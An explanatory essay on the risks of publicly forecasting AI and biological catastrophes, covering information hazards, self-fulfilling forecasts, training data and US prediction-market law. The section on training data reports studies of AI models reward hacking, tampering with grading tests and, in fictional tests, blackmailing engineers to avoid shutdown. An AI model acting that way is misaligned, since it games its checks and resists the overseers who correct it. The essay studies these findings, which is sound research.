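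Attackers probably got mixed messages from these publications. Experts in the 2025 study thought AI could multiply the danger, but the trial indicated that the AI of the time would not get amateurs through the laboratory work. An organiser who publishes only the alarming results leaves out the ones most likely to deter amateurs.

### What the institute has kept out of its forecasts

The summary of the 2025 study charts only six of the 13 imagined advances and gives medians without the experts' reasons. It does not describe these omissions as a precaution, and brevity would explain them equally well.

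The institute did take a precaution in 2022. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 14 questions on biology in its main contest but left out those on whether pathogens would kill a tenth of humanity or cause extinction. The organisers feared that forecasters might create information hazards by discussing these questions and writing down their reasons. Participants instead answered them in surveys before and after the contest, without explaining their answers. The institute then published the medians.

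This kept potentially dangerous reasoning out of the record, but it also hid the source of the tournament's largest disagreement about biology. The median biology expert put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure, yet the two groups were fairly close on narrower questions about laboratory accidents and biological weapons. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of dangers the other questions did not cover, or that one group had failed to connect its overall estimate with its detailed ones. Nobody can tell whether either explanation is right without the forecasters' written reasons. The 1% median is itself uncertain, because only seven biology experts completed the final survey.

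The organisers' cutoff was also odd, because the number of deaths in a question is a poor guide to how much its answer would help an attacker. In the main contest, teams wrote shared explanations of how likely an engineered pathogen was to kill more than 1% of humanity. If it is dangerous to explain how a pathogen could kill 10%, most of what someone would write about 1% is dangerous too.

The arguments Williams reports from the contest are general, and some would discourage an attacker. Many forecasters doubted that a government or terrorist group would choose a weapon that is expensive to develop and impossible to aim when it could use bullets or bombs. Forecasters also disagreed about how hard it would be to engineer a sufficiently dangerous pathogen, but the published summary does not explain how to do it.

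### Questions on RAND, Manifold and Metaculus

Public platforms have asked about the same danger in varying detail. The broadest question, in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, is about a major outbreak caused by bioengineering before 2030. The forecast in late 2025 was 7%, or about 1.8% a year over the following four years, which is six times the 0.3% in the institute's studies. Much of that gap may come from the wording, because RAND's question also covers outbreaks among animals and plants, and its headline sets no minimum number of deaths. A journalist who compared the two figures without reading the criteria could wrongly report that the forecasts disagree.

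RAND has also asked narrower questions. In one, forecasters gave a 46% chance that American, European or British agencies would bring a particular line of biological research under their rules for work with both peaceful and harmful uses. The question names a field, but the answer depends on what officials decide, so the forecast helps laboratories plan and gives an attacker almost no useful information. In another, RAND Forecasting Initiative forecasters gave a 38% chance that scientists would reach a certain technical milestone in synthetic biology by 2030. This is closer to forecasting what will become possible, though scientists would normally announce such a result themselves.

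The most troubling of these public questions is Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, which asks whether, by the end of 2026, AI will know enough to "fill in all the missing pieces" of a large-scale attack, a phrase from Dario Amodei's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. A model that could outline a plan but not supply the important details would not count. At one point the price implied a 64% chance.

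An attacker would learn little from the price that Amodei had not already told the Senate. The risk comes from settling the question, because the most convincing proof would be a complete plan. A trader who had bet on "yes" would have a small incentive to get one from a model and publish it. Manifold's play money makes this unlikely, but the same contract for real money would be a bad idea.

The question's author would accept a company's announcement instead, if it reported rigorous experiments showing expert-level knowledge. A commenter doubted that companies would be so explicit and expected something vaguer, such as a statement that a model had a "concerning" capacity to help. The author said such a statement would not be enough, but a careful company would probably choose that wording. The question could therefore resolve "no" even though a company had privately found that the answer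 was "yes", as can happen with a question about a hidden breach.

Metaculus' *Biosecurity Tournament* (2022) ran until January 2025 with 38 questions and $25,000 in prizes. It aimed to map future biological risks, direct money to the most useful defences and guide attention. Metaculus planned to share the forecasts with public health experts. Mapping risks deserves the most caution, since an attacker could also read a sufficiently detailed map. Questions about which defences work best can serve the other two aims without such a map.

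Metaculus hid the crowd's median forecast for about two months on most of the questions. That would have given health officials time to see a sensitive forecast before the public did and ask Metaculus to keep it hidden.

### Arranging the questions by how specific they are

The following table runs from the least specific kind of question to the most specific. The examples are deliberately general.

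| Subject of the question | Example | Use to defenders | Use to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | Will people cause an epidemic that kills 100,000 by 2030? | Setting budgets for vaccines, masks and clean air | Very little |
| Performance on a named test | Will any AI match top virologists on a given test by a given date? | Preparing rules before AI passes the test | A rough idea of when AI might help |
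| Effect of a safeguard | How much would compulsory checks on DNA orders reduce the risk? | Choosing which safeguards to require | A hint about which safeguards are weak |
| Choice among routes | Which way of carrying out an attack is most likely to succeed? | Guarding that route, where possible | A place to start |
| Choice among agents | Which pathogen would be most dangerous in an attacker's hands? | Developing specific vaccines and treatments | A shortlist |

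Finance ministries, hospitals and donors can use a forecast of overall risk to decide how much to spend, and it doesn't solve any of an attacker's practical problems.

Forecasts about a named test are useful for similar reasons. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers that would prompt action before a crisis. A government could decide in advance that a certain test score will bring stricter checks on DNA orders, then use forecasts to judge how soon the law must be ready. The trigger must be in place early because forecasts can be wrong. A government that had relied on the experts' dates for the virology test would have planned for the 2030s and been about five years late. But everyone could see that the forecast was wrong because the question named a test, and they could not have seen this if it had asked vaguely about "dangerous"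 AI.

A high score does not mean that an attack has become easy. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk, and the Active Site trial is a striking example of this gap. This is a reason to ask about several tests, including trials with real people. It is also safer to ask "Will any model pass?" than "Which company's model will score highest?", because answers to the second would direct an attacker to the most helpful product.

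Questions about safeguards are the first that can help attackers more than defenders. Suppose the annual risk is 1.2% without any safeguards, and forecasters think safeguard A alone would cut it to 0.5% and safeguard B alone to only 1.1%. If neither exists yet, legislators learn that they should require A, while an attacker learns little, since it is already obvious that nothing stands in the way. If B is already in force and A is not, an attacker learns from the same forecasts that experts consider the existing defence almost useless.

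It therefore makes sense to ask publicly about safeguards that governments are considering, and to ask in a closed setting about how an existing safeguard might fail. However, secrecy would protect the regulator from criticism as well as the public from attack, and a regulator who depends on B may prefer not to hear that it is weak. The organiser can limit this problem by publishing the risk that remains under all existing safeguards combined. If that figure stays close to 1.2%, legislators and journalists can see that the safeguards are failing without learning which one an attacker could exploit.

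The case against public forecasting is clearer for questions about routes and agents. The few people who can use the answers for defence are mainly vaccine developers, intelligence analysts and the companies that screen DNA orders, and a closed panel can give them the answers directly. Public answers would save an attacker much of the work of choosing a route and an agent. The pathogen contest that Karger and colleagues judged reckless falls into this category.

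RAND has adopted a similar division for an observatory that assesses the misuse of specialised AI tools for biology. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the public will see high-level summaries, and only trusted government audiences will see the detailed assessments.

Some detailed predictions are still worth making in public. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted attack may occur, whether by cyber, biological or chemical means. The paper studies mistakes that AI developers, distributors and governments can correct, rather than which route an attacker should choose. Describing what defenders are neglecting in detail is safer than detailing what attackers should do, as long as the mistakes can be fixed quickly.

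### Whether a probability alone is harmless

Supporters of openness often treat a bare probability as safe. For the broadest questions they are nearly right, and a little arithmetic shows why. Leaving accidents aside, the chance of a successful attack is roughly

chance that someone makes a serious attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

A forecast of 0.3% could mean a 30% chance of an attempt that would succeed one time in 100, or a 0.6% chance of an attempt that would succeed half the time. An attacker wants to know the chance of success but cannot work it out from the total. The institute's later survey also counted accidental releases, so an attacker could learn even less from its forecasts.

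Estimates made under two different assumptions can reveal more than a single estimate. When experts raise their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matches the best virologists, they imply that a lack of expertise is an important obstacle and that AI could help remove it. This might encourage an attacker to try an AI model first. The inference is weak, because the experts may have expected more attempts as well as more successes, but the 0.3% estimate alone would not have supported it at all.

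An attacker could also learn from the safeguard figures. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% suggests that experts have confidence in the safeguards as a group, which could encourage an attacker to act before governments adopt them or to look for places where they don't apply. Separate figures for each safeguard would show which one experts trust least. An organiser who wants to publish conditional forecasts should check what readers can learn from comparing them, as well as from each one alone.

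The probability that a small group would succeed if it made a serious attempt should never be public. Even if the question is short and mentions no pathogen or method, the answer isolates the factor that matters to an attacker. A forecast of 0.1% might discourage someone, but one of 40% would encourage anyone who had assumed the task was hopeless. The organiser cannot know in advance which answer the forecasters will give, and if only high forecasts were withheld, people would soon infer that a missing forecast was high.

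Forecasters can instead tie the forecast to general progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute does this on a public dashboard it launched in September 2026, where four leading AI models forecast catastrophes. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the models first predict the top score on a general index of AI ability six months ahead. When each model then assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Policymakers can learn from this that the models expect faster progress to bring more danger, without anyone learning which biological skill makes the difference.

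Automated forecasting also makes it easier to ask dangerous questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a system that runs every week and has each model submit a short rationale with its sources. Its dashboard covers human-caused epidemics at several levels of severity. A system that can answer hundreds of questions could just as easily rank attack routes and biological agents, so its operator has to restrict the questions and should screen any rationales before releasing them. Someone turned away by a public platform could also ask an AI model privately, and then the model's own safeguards matter more than the platform's rules.

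### Signals already public in company reports

The strongest reply to these worries is that attackers can already find most of the same information elsewhere. AI companies publish the results of biological safety tests in the reports that accompany new models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and that the three most common were publicly described. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that AI outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, so an attacker can learn that AI is good at virology without seeing a forecast.

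Companies and their trade bodies also discuss misuse openly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents working with specialised tools may make biological capabilities more accessible. Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude models for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. A reader of that disclosure already knows that other people think AI is worth trying for this purpose and that the company watches for such requests.

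The reply is convincing for forecasts of overall risk and of performance on a named test. But supporters of openness then have to explain why a forecast that adds nothing for attackers, because the information is already public, would add anything for defenders. The explanation is that defenders need different things. A health ministry that reads a test score in a company report still has to work out how much the score should change its spending. A forecast that translates the score into a chance of 100,000 deaths helps the ministry decide, and is of no use to an attacker.

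The reply is much less convincing for questions about safeguards. A company report describes one company's models and contains little information about how their protections compare with checks on DNA orders. A panel of experts who compared every layer of defence would produce new information that an attacker could use immediately. The reply fails altogether for questions about routes and agents. The individual facts may be scattered through the scientific literature, but the literature doesn't contain a ranking by 46 experts, which would save an attacker the most time.

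## Whether publishing a forecast changes the chance of the event

Publishing a forecast can change the chance of the event because people act on what they expect. This can happen even if nobody bets on the forecast, leaks a secret through it or learns a method from it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named one form of this effect the self-fulfilling prophecy. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), Merton meant a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make the belief true. In his invented example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank will fail, so depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails. A self-defeating forecast instead leads people to prevent what it predicts, as when engineers hear that a dam will probably burst and repair it.

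Publishing a forecast can change the chance of an event only if someone believes the forecast and acts on it, and the event depends on what they do. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes a school experiment from the 1960s. Researchers told teachers that a test had identified children about to make remarkable intellectual gains. In fact, the researchers had picked about 20% of the pupils at random. Eight months later, those children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than their classmates'.

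Sometimes publishing a forecast changes only whether the event is recorded. Some American police departments use software to predict where crime will be high and send extra officers there, who then record crimes that nobody would otherwise have noticed. Similarly, a forecast of a security breach at an AI company could come true if it led companies to search their systems harder and find a breach they would otherwise have missed.

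### Whether a public forecast can stay accurate

If people react to a forecast, the forecaster can try to allow for their reaction. But the adjusted forecast will cause a different reaction, which seems to call for another adjustment, and so on. Herbert Simon, who was studying election polls, showed in 1954 that the adjustments need not go on forever. Grunberg and Modigliani showed the same in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954).

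Let g(p) be the true chance of an event after someone publishes the forecast p. If the forecast is 0%, the true chance cannot be lower, and if the forecast is 100%, the true chance cannot be higher. So if g(p) changes without sudden jumps, it must equal p for at least one forecast from 0% to 100%. Such a forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it is still accurate after people have reacted to it.

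The simplest case is a straight line:

g(p) = a + bp

Here a is the chance of the event after a published forecast of zero, and b is the strength of the reaction. An accurate forecast satisfies p = a + bp, which gives

p = a / (1 − b)

Suppose a published forecast of disaster makes AI companies fear a rival's breakthrough and skip safety tests, so that each percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the chance of disaster. Then b is 0.5. If the forecast instead leads officials to prepare so well that each point in it lowers the chance of disaster by one point, b is −1.

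| Published forecast | True chance if fear adds to the danger (a = 2%, b = 0.5) | True chance if people prepare (a = 10%, b = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 10% |
| 2% | 3% | 8% |
| 4% | **4%** | 6% |
| 5% | 4.5% | **5%** |
| 8% | 6% | 2% |

When fear adds to the danger, the accurate forecast is 4%, double the chance after a published zero. When people prepare, it is 5%, so the warning halves the risk. (The straight line makes sense only for small forecasts. In the second case, a forecast above 10% would give a negative chance.)

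Forecasters on a platform can often reach the accurate forecast by updating repeatedly. In the first case, a forecast of 2% makes the true chance 3%, so forecasters move to 3%, which makes it 3.5%, and the forecast eventually settles at 4%. In the second case, a forecast of 10% cuts the chance to zero and a forecast of zero brings it back to 10%, so forecasters who fully correct themselves each time never settle. If they moved only halfway, they would reach the accurate forecast of 5% in one step.

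Comparing the accurate forecast with a published zero can mislead, because people who see no forecast still have beliefs, and the effect of publication depends on those beliefs. If AI companies already assume the chance of disaster is 10%, the first formula puts the true chance at 7%, and publishing the accurate forecast lowers it to 4%. But if officials in the second case already assume 8%, their preparations have cut the chance to 2%, and publishing the accurate forecast would lead them to prepare less, raising the chance to 5%.

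Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even a well-behaved model economy may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the prediction uses a very narrow class of data. An abrupt change in how people respond to a forecast can also make accuracy impossible. Suppose a government promises to close a laboratory if the forecast of an accident reaches 5%. The chance of an accident is 6% if the laboratory stays open and 1% if it closes. Any forecast below 5% is too low because the laboratory stays open, and any forecast of 5% or more is too high because the laboratory closes.

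### Why accuracy scores do not favour the safer forecast

There can also be several accurate forecasts, some much more dangerous than others. Performative prediction is the study of predictions that influence what they predict. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

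g(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so all three forecasts are self-consistent. The table gives the expected Brier score (lower is better) for these and a few other forecasts.

| Published chance of a run | True chance afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
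| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same score, although the bank will probably survive the first and collapse after the second. The Brier score depends only on the distance between forecast and outcome, so it ignores the harm to depositors. Worse, a forecaster who cared only about the score would announce that a run was certain, which would exaggerate the risk but make a run so likely that the forecast would usually be right.

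Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions, an organiser can design a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to a self-consistent one. Such a rule favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast, so the organiser could in principle choose a version that favours the lowest chance of disaster. But the payments would be very uneven. In the paper's illustration, accuracy might be worth millions of dollars for forecasts near two-thirds and a few cents for forecasts near one-half. For questions with three or more possible answers, no rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast will be this close to a self-consistent one.

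The temptation matters most when one forecaster has a large audience, as a popular AI system might. On a platform with thousands of forecasters, hardly anyone can move the published figure enough to change the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a market in which each trader has little influence settles near a self-consistent forecast, though not necessarily the safe one. In the bank example, forecasters who start at 55% and keep updating end at 10%, while those who start at 65% end at 90%. The effect of the starting forecast is a good reason to hide the crowd's forecast until enough people have answered, as Metaculus does.

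### Racing, imitation and fatalism

AI companies may speed up if they think a rival is close to a breakthrough. An article in Salon (2024) argues that the people who warned most loudly about AI catastrophe did more than anyone to start the race towards human-level AI. Their papers, books and conferences made the idea popular, and many of them went to work for the leading companies. The discussion thread *Examples of self fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* suggests *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted very rapid progress, as a later case.

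These arguments show that some of the people who issued the warnings also built the technology, but not how much the warnings sped up the race, and the companies also had obvious commercial reasons to compete. AI companies can make their own forecasts from private data, so another public forecast probably changes their plans very little. Governments rely more on public information and may react more strongly.

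The content of the forecast matters too. Rivals have a reason to hurry if a forecast gives a date for a breakthrough, and a reason to slow down if it predicts that a race will end badly. The scenario *AI 2027* did both. It says in a footnote, quoted in a comment on *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, that its writers did not hope to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and that they hope the events do not happen. Readers may still pay more attention to the date than to the warning.

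People with no bet on an attack might also imitate it after reading about it in a forecasting question. The closest thing to evidence is al-Zawahiri's email about biological weapons, which did not concern a forecast. Lowering the forecast from 5% to 1% would do little to prevent imitation, because the attacker would copy the idea in the question.

Fatalism could make a disaster more likely if people who expect to fail stop trying to prevent it. In a passage quoted in *Examples of self fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, Dario Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". This is plausible but unproven. If Amodei is right, a forecast of 5% might encourage preparation, while a forecast of 95% might discourage it. As with the bank, either the low forecast or the high one could then prove accurate if published.

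There is better evidence that confidence in a good outcome can lead people to take risks. Days before the 2016 US presidential election, the FBI director James Comey told Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that he had assumed Clinton would win and that this influenced his decision. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* includes this case and the more speculative claim that confident forecasts kept some of Clinton's supporters at home. Comey's admission does not tie his assumption to a particular forecast, but it suggests that an official who reads that AI catastrophe has a 1% chance might take a risk that the forecasters assumed nobody would take.

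### Why a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Supporters of public forecasting hope mainly that it will help people prepare. In the best-known example, forecasters warned in the summer of 2014 that the West African Ebola epidemic might reach 1.4 million cases by early 2015 without further intervention. The actual number was far lower. People later described the forecast as a "call to arms" that helped trigger the international response.

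The forecast may well have saved lives, but it's hard to tell how many. Governments were also reacting to the deaths they could already see, and cases might have stayed below 1.4 million even without foreign help, because frightened people avoid contact with the sick. We therefore can't tell from this one case how often warnings work.

If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the forecaster seems to have been wrong. This is known as the warning paradox. Suppose an observer thinks two explanations of an alarming forecast are equally likely. Either disaster was certain without a response and the response had an 80% chance of preventing it, or there was never any danger. If no disaster follows, the chance that the warning was justified falls only from 50% to 44% (0.8 / 1.8). Many people would treat the lack of a disaster as proof of a false alarm, and might ignore the next warning.

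Self-fulfilling forecasts create the opposite error by giving forecasters undeserved credit. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* points out that people rarely look for a mistake in a prediction that came true. If a forecast sets off a bank run, the forecaster will appear to have seen it coming. A forecaster will seem to have panicked if the warning prevents the run. Track records can therefore mislead whenever many people act on the forecasts, which is another reason to judge forecasters mainly on questions that their answers cannot affect.

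An organiser can make warnings easier to judge by publishing what each forecast assumes, such as "no new safeguards before 2028", and which early signs would show that a response was working. In an epidemic, researchers can compare the growth in cases before and after the response. A single AI catastrophe provides no series of cases to compare, so the organiser would have to count smaller events, such as attempted thefts of model weights that a new security measure stopped.

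### Text about AI misbehaviour in training data

Forecasts can also become training data for AI systems. A company first trains a language model to predict vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet (pretraining), and then trains it to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). If the internet is full of predictions that AI systems will deceive people, a model might learn to predict deception from AI systems and then deceive people itself. Researchers call such harmful behaviour misaligned. This route has much better experimental evidence than the others.

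In January 2025 Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, reported testing this idea at Anthropic. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing what the user wanted. They trained models on invented documents that stated that Anthropic's model Claude often does this but contained no demonstrations of it. The largest model's rate of reward hacking was 4.7% before this training, 9.1% after it, and 3.5% after training on documents stating that Claude never reward hacks. Realistic post-training removed almost all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deception and tampering with the tests that graded the model's code, but some milder effects remained.

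In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues went further by training four models from scratch. The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data. For two of them, invented documents about AI systems behaving badly or well made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with one acceptable and one misaligned choice, some of them based on AI forecasts, including *AI 2027*. The table gives the results before post-training.

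| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices in scenarios like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing most discussion of AI from the ordinary training text cut misaligned choices by about a third or more. Adding more bad examples changed behaviour much less than adding good ones, and had no effect in unfamiliar scenarios. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct, though adding the bad examples late in training had lasting effects.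 The forum version of *Alignment Pretraining* reports that later training on harmless material moved models back towards their earlier rates of misaligned choices.

These models were small and only had to pick between two answers. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a larger model similar to its o4-mini. Before the model learned to reason, the researchers trained it on about 230,000 documents describing either good or bad behaviour. Afterwards, small differences remained on the original scenarios. On more realistic tests, including some in which the model acted as an agent, the two versions behaved about equally well, and on one benchmark the version that had read about bad behaviour did better. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, but they are the best reason to doubt that the large effects in small models carry over to the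 products people use.

They may carry over when a model meets a situation that its safety training did not cover. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the models had treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to what they had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories of admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

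Text that isn't about AI can also have this effect. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants pick up traits from human characters who resemble them, and *Social Priors* (2026) finds that descriptions of the people who use AI affect how far models trust and cooperate with others. Removing every gloomy forecast from the internet would therefore leave much of this influence in place.

One forecasting question is far too short to matter. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens (pieces of words), or about 44 million words. Matching that would take nearly 150,000 forecasting questions of 300 words each, all stating that AI misbehaves. Forecasts on most real questions also put the probability of bad behaviour well below 100%, whereas the experiment's invented documents described it as a fact.

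The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, makes a similar case in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The group calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean" and expects post-training to shape models much more than pretraining does. The finding by Kutasov and colleagues is an exception to the second point. But the group also argues that AI companies should solve the problem by filtering their training data, which is far more practical than asking everyone to stop writing about AI risks. The later success of adding positive stories strengthens that argument.

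*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post written soon after the experiment by Hu and colleagues, recommends keeping most discussion of AI dangers public. It makes exceptions for dangers that nobody has discussed before, that only a specialist would think of, or that would be especially horrific. Publishing such ideas could also help human attackers, which is a stronger reason to withhold them. A platform could show the remaining questions only to people who log in. Anyone could still take part, and companies that collect public web pages for training would be less likely to pick up the questions.

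### Conditional questions

An organiser can often avoid the effect of officials' reactions by asking a conditional question, which asks forecasters what will happen if someone makes a certain decision. For the laboratory that no single forecast could describe accurately, forecasters could put the chance of an accident at 6% if it stays open and 1% if it closes. Both figures remain accurate after the government reads them and decides. The Ebola forecast was also conditional, but some readers remembered only "1.4 million cases" and not the condition.

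One forecast in every such pair goes untested. If the laboratory closes, nobody learns whether the chance of an accident would have been 6% had it stayed open, so the organiser has to cancel that forecast without scoring it. Forecasters therefore have little reason to forecast carefully for an option they expect the government to reject.

Conditional forecasts can also make a good safeguard look harmful. Governments tend to adopt safeguards when they see danger, so the forecast probability of catastrophe can be higher if a safeguard is adopted than if it isn't, even when the safeguard reduces the risk.

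| | Very dangerous | Slightly dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government adopts the safeguard | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the safeguard | 10% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the safeguard | 6% | 1% |

The safeguard reduces the risk from 10% to 6% if AI is very dangerous, and from 2% to 1% if it is not. But if the government adopts the safeguard, AI is probably very dangerous, so the correct forecast is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1%, or 5%. If the government does not adopt it, the correct forecast is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. A minister who compared these two forecasts would wrongly conclude that the safeguard increases the risk. Choosing at random when to adopt a safeguard would remove this bias, but few governments would leave protection against a catastrophe to chance. It is more practical to ask forecasters to assume that the government adopts the safeguard for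 an unrelated reason, such as a change of minister, although the organiser may never be able to score their answers.

Traders may also try to influence the decision. Brown and McCormick cite a proof that in some markets of this kind, a well-informed trader can profit by getting the decision-maker to choose a worse option. Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two safeguards has the lower forecast of disaster. Market prices imply a 1% risk under safeguard A, which is correct, and a 10% risk under safeguard B, where the true risk is 4%. A trader who knows this can profit only if the government chooses B, because the market cancels all bets on the rejected option. So the trader pushes the price for A up to 12% and bets against disaster under B until its price falls to 4%. The government then chooses B, and the trader gets back the money spent on A. The trader expects to profit from the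 bets on B, while the public faces a 4% risk of disaster instead of 1%. A prediction poll that pays a flat fee removes this motive.

Even a perfect pair of conditional forecasts accounts only for the decision named in the question. Rival companies, voters and attackers can also read the forecasts, and their reactions may change the risk under either option.

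## How United States law sorts the questions that may be traded

Anyone in the United States can publish a forecast that somebody will attack a data centre. Selling a contract that pays out if the attack happens is harder, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees futures markets, can forbid exchanges from listing it. Congress gave the CFTC this power in 2010, and on 4 December 2026 the agency approved a new rule on how it will use the power.

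Until 2000 an exchange needed the CFTC's approval for every new contract and had to show that trading it would not be contrary to the public interest. The CFTC took this to mean, among other things, that the contract should have an economic purpose, such as protecting farmers against a fall in prices. It never prohibited a contract for lacking such a purpose, according to its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the June proposal that led to the new rule. Congress dropped the requirement in 2000. Today an exchange can certify that its contract complies with the law and open trading on the next business day.

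Exchanges must still avoid contracts that traders could readily manipulate, whatever the subject. For a few subjects, Congress added a further check.

### The statute's list

Section 5c(c)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which lawyers call the special rule, lists these subjects:

- activity that is unlawful under any federal or state law
- terrorism
- assassination
- war
- gaming
- similar activities that the Commission adds by regulation (by June 2026 it had added none)

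Exchanges must refuse to offer a contract on a listed subject only if the Commission finds that it is contrary to the public interest, a finding the Commission "may" make but is not required to. Congress forbids futures on onions and on films' box-office takings outright, but it left contracts on terrorism to the Commission's judgement.

The only record of legislators discussing the special rule before it passed is a short Senate exchange between Dianne Feinstein and Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision. Lincoln wanted to stop both markets that would let people "profit from devastating events" and gambling on events such as the Super Bowl. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission, she said she had changed her mind about the Super Bowl because she now thought it had real commercial importance. But she still wanted to prohibit contracts that refer directly to specific acts of terrorism,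 the assassination of named people or military operations.

### From a ban to case-by-case decisions

The Commission first implemented the special rule in 2011 with Regulation 40.11, which prohibited exchanges from listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" a listed activity. The law firm Cahill points out that the regulation neither defined the activities nor specifically required the public-interest analysis the statute calls for. The Commission now maintains that it never applied the regulation as an automatic ban, because Congress had not given it the power to impose one.

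By June 2026 the Commission had used the special rule to block contracts only twice. In 2012 it blocked contracts on election results from the exchange Nadex, and in 2023 it blocked Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress. Kalshi sued and won, and the Commission dropped its appeal in May 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). An exchange can learn little from either case about how the Commission would treat a contract on an attack.

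In 2024 the Commission proposed to treat every contract on a listed activity as contrary to the public interest. A statement on the CFTC's website opposed the plan and said a prohibition has two separate conditions: the contract must involve a listed activity, and the Commission must find that it is contrary to the public interest. Under the proposal, any contract that met the first condition would automatically have met the second. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2026. Mayer Brown reports that it wanted to reconsider the plan because of its disputes with state regulators, who claim authority over some of the same contracts.

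The December 2026 rule keeps the main parts of the June proposal, including a narrower meaning of "involve", a separate decision on each contract and a 90-day review. It takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

Much of the money traded on prediction markets goes into sports contracts. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, reports that trading in these contracts reached about $6 billion in December 2025 alone. That was nearly a quarter of the trading on all registered prediction markets that year.

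### When a contract involves a listed activity

According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), a contract now involves a listed activity only if payment depends on whether an event tied to that activity happens, how far it extends, or some contingency within it.

A contract on whether a missile will hit a data centre is on the list, because payment depends on an act of war. A contract on whether a cloud company will report an outage of more than 24 hours is probably not, even if traders are thinking about missiles when they buy it. The distinction makes sense for ordinary commodities, since otherwise a wheat contract might count as a war contract whenever armies fought over farmland.

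The narrower test, however, would not cover a contract on the damage from sabotage if the contract did not mention the attack. Someone willing to cut a cable for money would gain just as much from that contract as from one on the attack itself. The Commission would then have to rely on the general duty to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate.

### The 90-day review

EconoTimes gives the following timetable.

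| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 10 days of listing | The review must begin |
| By day 15 | The exchange receives the Commission's concerns in writing |
| By day 30 | The exchange may reply and offer changes or safeguards |
| By day 60 | The head of market oversight may recommend a decision, if the Commission's top lawyer agrees |
| By day 70 | The exchange may respond to the recommendation |
| By day 90 | The Commission may issue a final order |

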